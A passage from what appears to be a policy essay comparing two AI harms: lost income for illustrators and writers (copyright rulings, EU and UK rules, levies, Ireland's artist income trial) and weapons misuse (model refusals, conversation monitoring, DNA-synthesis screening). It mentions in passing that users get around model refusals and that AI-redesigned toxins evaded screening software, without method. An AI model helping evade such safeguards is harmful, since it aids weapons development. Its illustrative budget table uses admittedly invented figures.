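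The ruling may not help an illustrator whose pictures were used to train an image generator, even though the generator also sells pictures. ROSS's system only found passages in existing opinions and wrote nothing new, whereas developers of generative AI argue that their models turn the training material into something different, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes. The ruling also binds trial courts in only a few eastern states, while most of the large suits against AI companies are in California and New York.

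Advocates disagree about how far the reasoning will spread. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, took the view of the rights holders' group that published the article. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argued that the decision harms fair use and that the headnotes should not have received copyright protection. Copyright lawyers expect the pending AI cases to test the reasoning early, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

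Two California judges favoured AI companies in June 2025, for very different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). The piracy ruling led to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Alsup dismissed the fear that AI would produce competing books by comparing training to teaching schoolchildren to write well.

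Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called that comparison inapt. He thought a model could reduce human authors' sales by flooding the market with similar books, and that this could often make unlicensed training illegal. Meta won because the plaintiffs had presented almost no evidence of this harm. As EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out, both decisions depended on the facts of each case, so neither settles the question for other companies.

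Authors now have better evidence. For example, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue per human-written novel fell in most genres as AI novels spread. Meta could reply that a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books would have caused the same fall, and that copyright law penalises only the copying.

European law, by contrast, lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for data mining, including commercial training, unless the owner has opted out. Under the code's copyright chapter, signatories agree to respect machine-readable opt-outs, avoid known piracy sites and not bypass paywalls. They must also give creators a way to complain and try to prevent infringing output. The chapter doesn't require them to pay anyone. Opting out is also hard for an illustrator whose pictures other people have posted on sites she doesn't control.

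The British government once preferred a similar opt-out system. Only 3% of more than 10,000 responses to its consultation supported the idea, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. The government dropped its preference in March 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) explains that the government backed no other reform, so commercial AI training in Britain still requires a licence. This requirement gives creators limited protection, because a company can train its model abroad. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its main claim against the maker of Stable Diffusion in 2025 for lack of evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

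The government's economists could not say which option would be best. They estimated economic effects but did not attempt a full cost-benefit analysis, because the evidence had large gaps (Faegre Drinker, 2026). A consultation on digital replicas and a possible new "personality right" was to follow (Osborne Clarke, *Opted out*, 2026). Such a right could help a voice actor whose voice has been cloned, but probably not a copywriter.

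### What models refuse

Anthropic's published principles list serious help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons among the few things its Claude models must never provide, whatever the user's reason. OpenAI's models also refuse such help. Users sometimes get around these refusals, but neither company intends to make exceptions for ordinary users.

The rules about artists have large exceptions. When OpenAI released a new image generator in March 2025, it blocked requests for an individual living artist's style but allowed studio styles. Within days, social media was full of pictures imitating Studio Ghibli, whose co-founder Hayao Miyazaki is alive and largely created that style. Writers get even less protection. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, language models imitated acclaimed authors whenever the researchers asked.

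Even a complete ban on imitating living artists would save few jobs. A café owner who wants a drawing of a croissant for her menu doesn't ask for a particular illustrator's style, so the model would have to refuse to draw the croissant to protect the illustrator's fee.

This makes refusal rules poor evidence of which harm is larger. A company loses little by turning away the very few customers who want a weapon, but it would lose the product if it refused to make illustrations. Ranking the harms by penalty can also reverse the order, since Anthropic's payment to authors and publishers was 1,500 times the highest fine for one violation of SB 53.

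### Tools against weapons misuse

Refusals are inexpensive and apply immediately to every customer of a closed model. But they protect only that model, and an attacker can use another, including an open-weight one. They also hinder scientists, because a filter can't easily tell a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one. A strict filter therefore delays useful medicine, but loosening it lets more dangerous requests through.

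Monitoring can catch people who spread a project over many harmless-looking questions. Anthropic found its five worrying biology cases this way. But monitoring requires a company to search its users' conversations, which many people use for private matters, and it doesn't show what they do elsewhere.

DNA-synthesis screening applies regardless of which AI model advised the customer. A firm that makes DNA to order compares each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checks that the customer is a legitimate laboratory. The two checks work together, since a hospital may have a good reason to order a sequence that would be suspicious in a stranger's order.

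The checks have been unreliable. In a test at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

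Such results support improving screening rather than abandoning it. A stronger objection is that careful firms pay for checks while careless rivals charge less, so a legal requirement would help more than another voluntary promise. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, which a law covering only mail-order suppliers would miss.

Axios reported that RAND has proposed nine measures that combine limits on information and materials with early detection and deterrence. Some would restrict biological tools and data that anyone can now download. RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, would let only approved scientists use the most easily misused data, but acknowledged that biology is open because openness saves lives. Small universities in poor countries would probably have the most trouble getting approved.

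Some measures are worth having even if no terrorist ever attempts an attack. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes that people show they meet laboratory safety standards before they get access to the riskiest models. The standards would prevent accidents, which are much more common than attacks, and would make unauthorised work easier to notice.

### Ways to pay creative workers

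A licensing rule would require AI companies to get permission before training on a work. This would address the complaint that they took work without asking, but it would pay creators only for the use of their existing work, not for the future jobs they lose. A young illustrator with a small portfolio could lose her whole career and receive almost nothing, while a photo agency with millions of pictures does well. Small AI companies also could not afford the licences, so the rule may leave the market to a few rich ones.

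A levy avoids millions of separate negotiations. Many European countries already charge a small fee on devices that can copy music and films, and collecting societies divide the money among rights holders. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a similar system for AI, under which developers could train on any lawfully accessed work but would owe royalties through a central body. Each person might get very little, however. A 5% levy on the $14.2 billion that consumers spent on AI tools in 2025 would raise $710 million, or about $24 for each of 30 million creative workers. Including business spending would raise each share, but probably not to the price of one lost commission.

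Collective bargaining deals directly with jobs. After a 148-day strike in 2023, American screenwriters won a contract under which AI output does not count as a writer's material, so studios can't use it to cut a writer's credit or pay. Bargaining works best where a few employers need a unionised workforce. Illustrators have thousands of small clients who can stop hiring them, and American freelancers who agree on minimum fees risk breaking antitrust law. Since 2022 the EU has allowed many self-employed people to bargain together.

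Income support is the only one of these tools that has been tested in a randomised trial. In 2022 Ireland chose 2,000 artists by lottery from about 8,200 eligible applicants and paid each €325 a week for three years. Researchers compared them with a group of applicants who were not selected. Recipients earned over €500 a month more from their art than the comparison group and about €280 less from other work. The consulting firm Alma Economics calculated that the scheme produced about €1.39 in benefits for each euro of net public cost. The government has since decided to make such a scheme permanent.

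Most of the benefit behind the €1.39 figure, nearly €80 million of a little over €100 million, is a money value for the artists' improved wellbeing. Three years of guaranteed income would improve almost anyone's wellbeing, so the figure is weaker evidence that artists in particular should get the money. The artists who missed out may also have felt worse because they lost the lottery, which would exaggerate the benefit.

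The trial also did not test a remedy for AI displacement. It supported working artists whether or not they had lost clients to AI, and it did nothing to increase demand for their work. The payments came to €50,700 per artist over three years, roughly half of the $112,000 in pay that a displaced worker loses under the moderate estimate. But the trial shows that a government can keep artists working at a predictable cost without having to prove which commissions were lost to AI.

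### The larger harm is not always the first priority

Suppose a government has $400 million to spend on reducing the two harms. The table uses invented returns for weapons safeguards and the Irish ratio for returns on support for artists.

| Next $100 million | Benefit from weapons safeguards | Benefit from support for artists |
|---|---|---|
| First | $2 billion | $139 million |
| Second | $500 million | $139 million |
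| Third | $120 million | $139 million |
| Fourth | $50 million | $139 million |

The best plan is to spend the first $200 million on safeguards and the rest on artists, for a total benefit of about $2.8 billion. Spending everything on safeguards would give slightly less, and spending everything on artists would give $556 million.

The ranking of the two harms by size could reverse without changing how the money is spent. If displacement turns out to be twice as large as expected, the plan stays the same, because another grant still does $139 million of good. If the weapons risk is half as large as expected, the first two rows fall to $1 billion and $250 million, and safeguards still come first.

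Different inputs would change the plan. If the first $100 million spent on safeguards prevented only $100 million of harm, perhaps because attackers had moved to open models, all the money should go to the artists. A government therefore needs to know what each measure achieves. Researchers can study this more easily than the yearly chance of an epidemic.

The money for addressing these two harms seldom comes from one budget. AI companies pay for their own filters, and DNA suppliers pay for screening. If OpenAI spent less on biological testing, the savings would not go to illustrators.

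### Where the two compete

Staff time is a constraint in some offices. The European Commission's AI Office oversees both chapters of the code, so the time an official spends checking biological tests can't go to copyright complaints. But the two jobs need different skills, so moving a virologist to copyright work would achieve little.

Lawmakers' time is also limited, but disagreement over what the law should be may be a bigger obstacle for creators than lack of attention. The British government spent five years consulting on copyright and AI and still chose none of its four main options. More hearings would not have reconciled the record labels with the technology companies.

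The hardest conflict is over open-weight models. Limiting their release would reduce the weapons risk, but it could also let a few companies with closed models raise prices. More of the income that illustrators lose would then become profit for those companies, and less would reach new users. Artists who run free models on their own computers would also lose a tool.

This conflict is only partial. A model that only makes pictures can't explain how to grow a virus, so a rule based on a model's biological knowledge could exempt it. Limits on general-purpose models might even help creators in one respect, because a levy has to be collected from a company with revenue, and free downloads don't produce any.

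### Measures that could help with both

Developers could disclose what they trained on. EU law already requires a public summary of training content, which can help creators find out which developers to ask for payment. *Deep Ignorance* removed documents about dangerous pathogens from its training data. Safety researchers could use fuller records to check whether a developer had done the same.

Each group needs different details about the training data. A list of websites won't tell an illustrator whether a model trained on her pictures, and a complete public list of the dangerous documents would show attackers what to read. A search service where artists could look up their own work might solve the first problem, and confidential access for auditors would solve the second. Developers object that their choice of data is a trade secret, but that is a better argument against publishing everything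 than against letting an auditor see it.

The law could also make developers liable for more of the harm they make possible. If a company had to pay for a foreseeable attack, both the company and its insurer would have a reason to make sure it tested carefully before release. Copyright liability has already changed how AI companies obtain books.

But liability works only when a court can trace the harm to a company that can pay. Lawyers would struggle to prove that an attack depended on a chatbot's advice, and a large epidemic would cost more than almost any company could pay. An illustrator who loses a client to a lawfully trained model has no one to sue.
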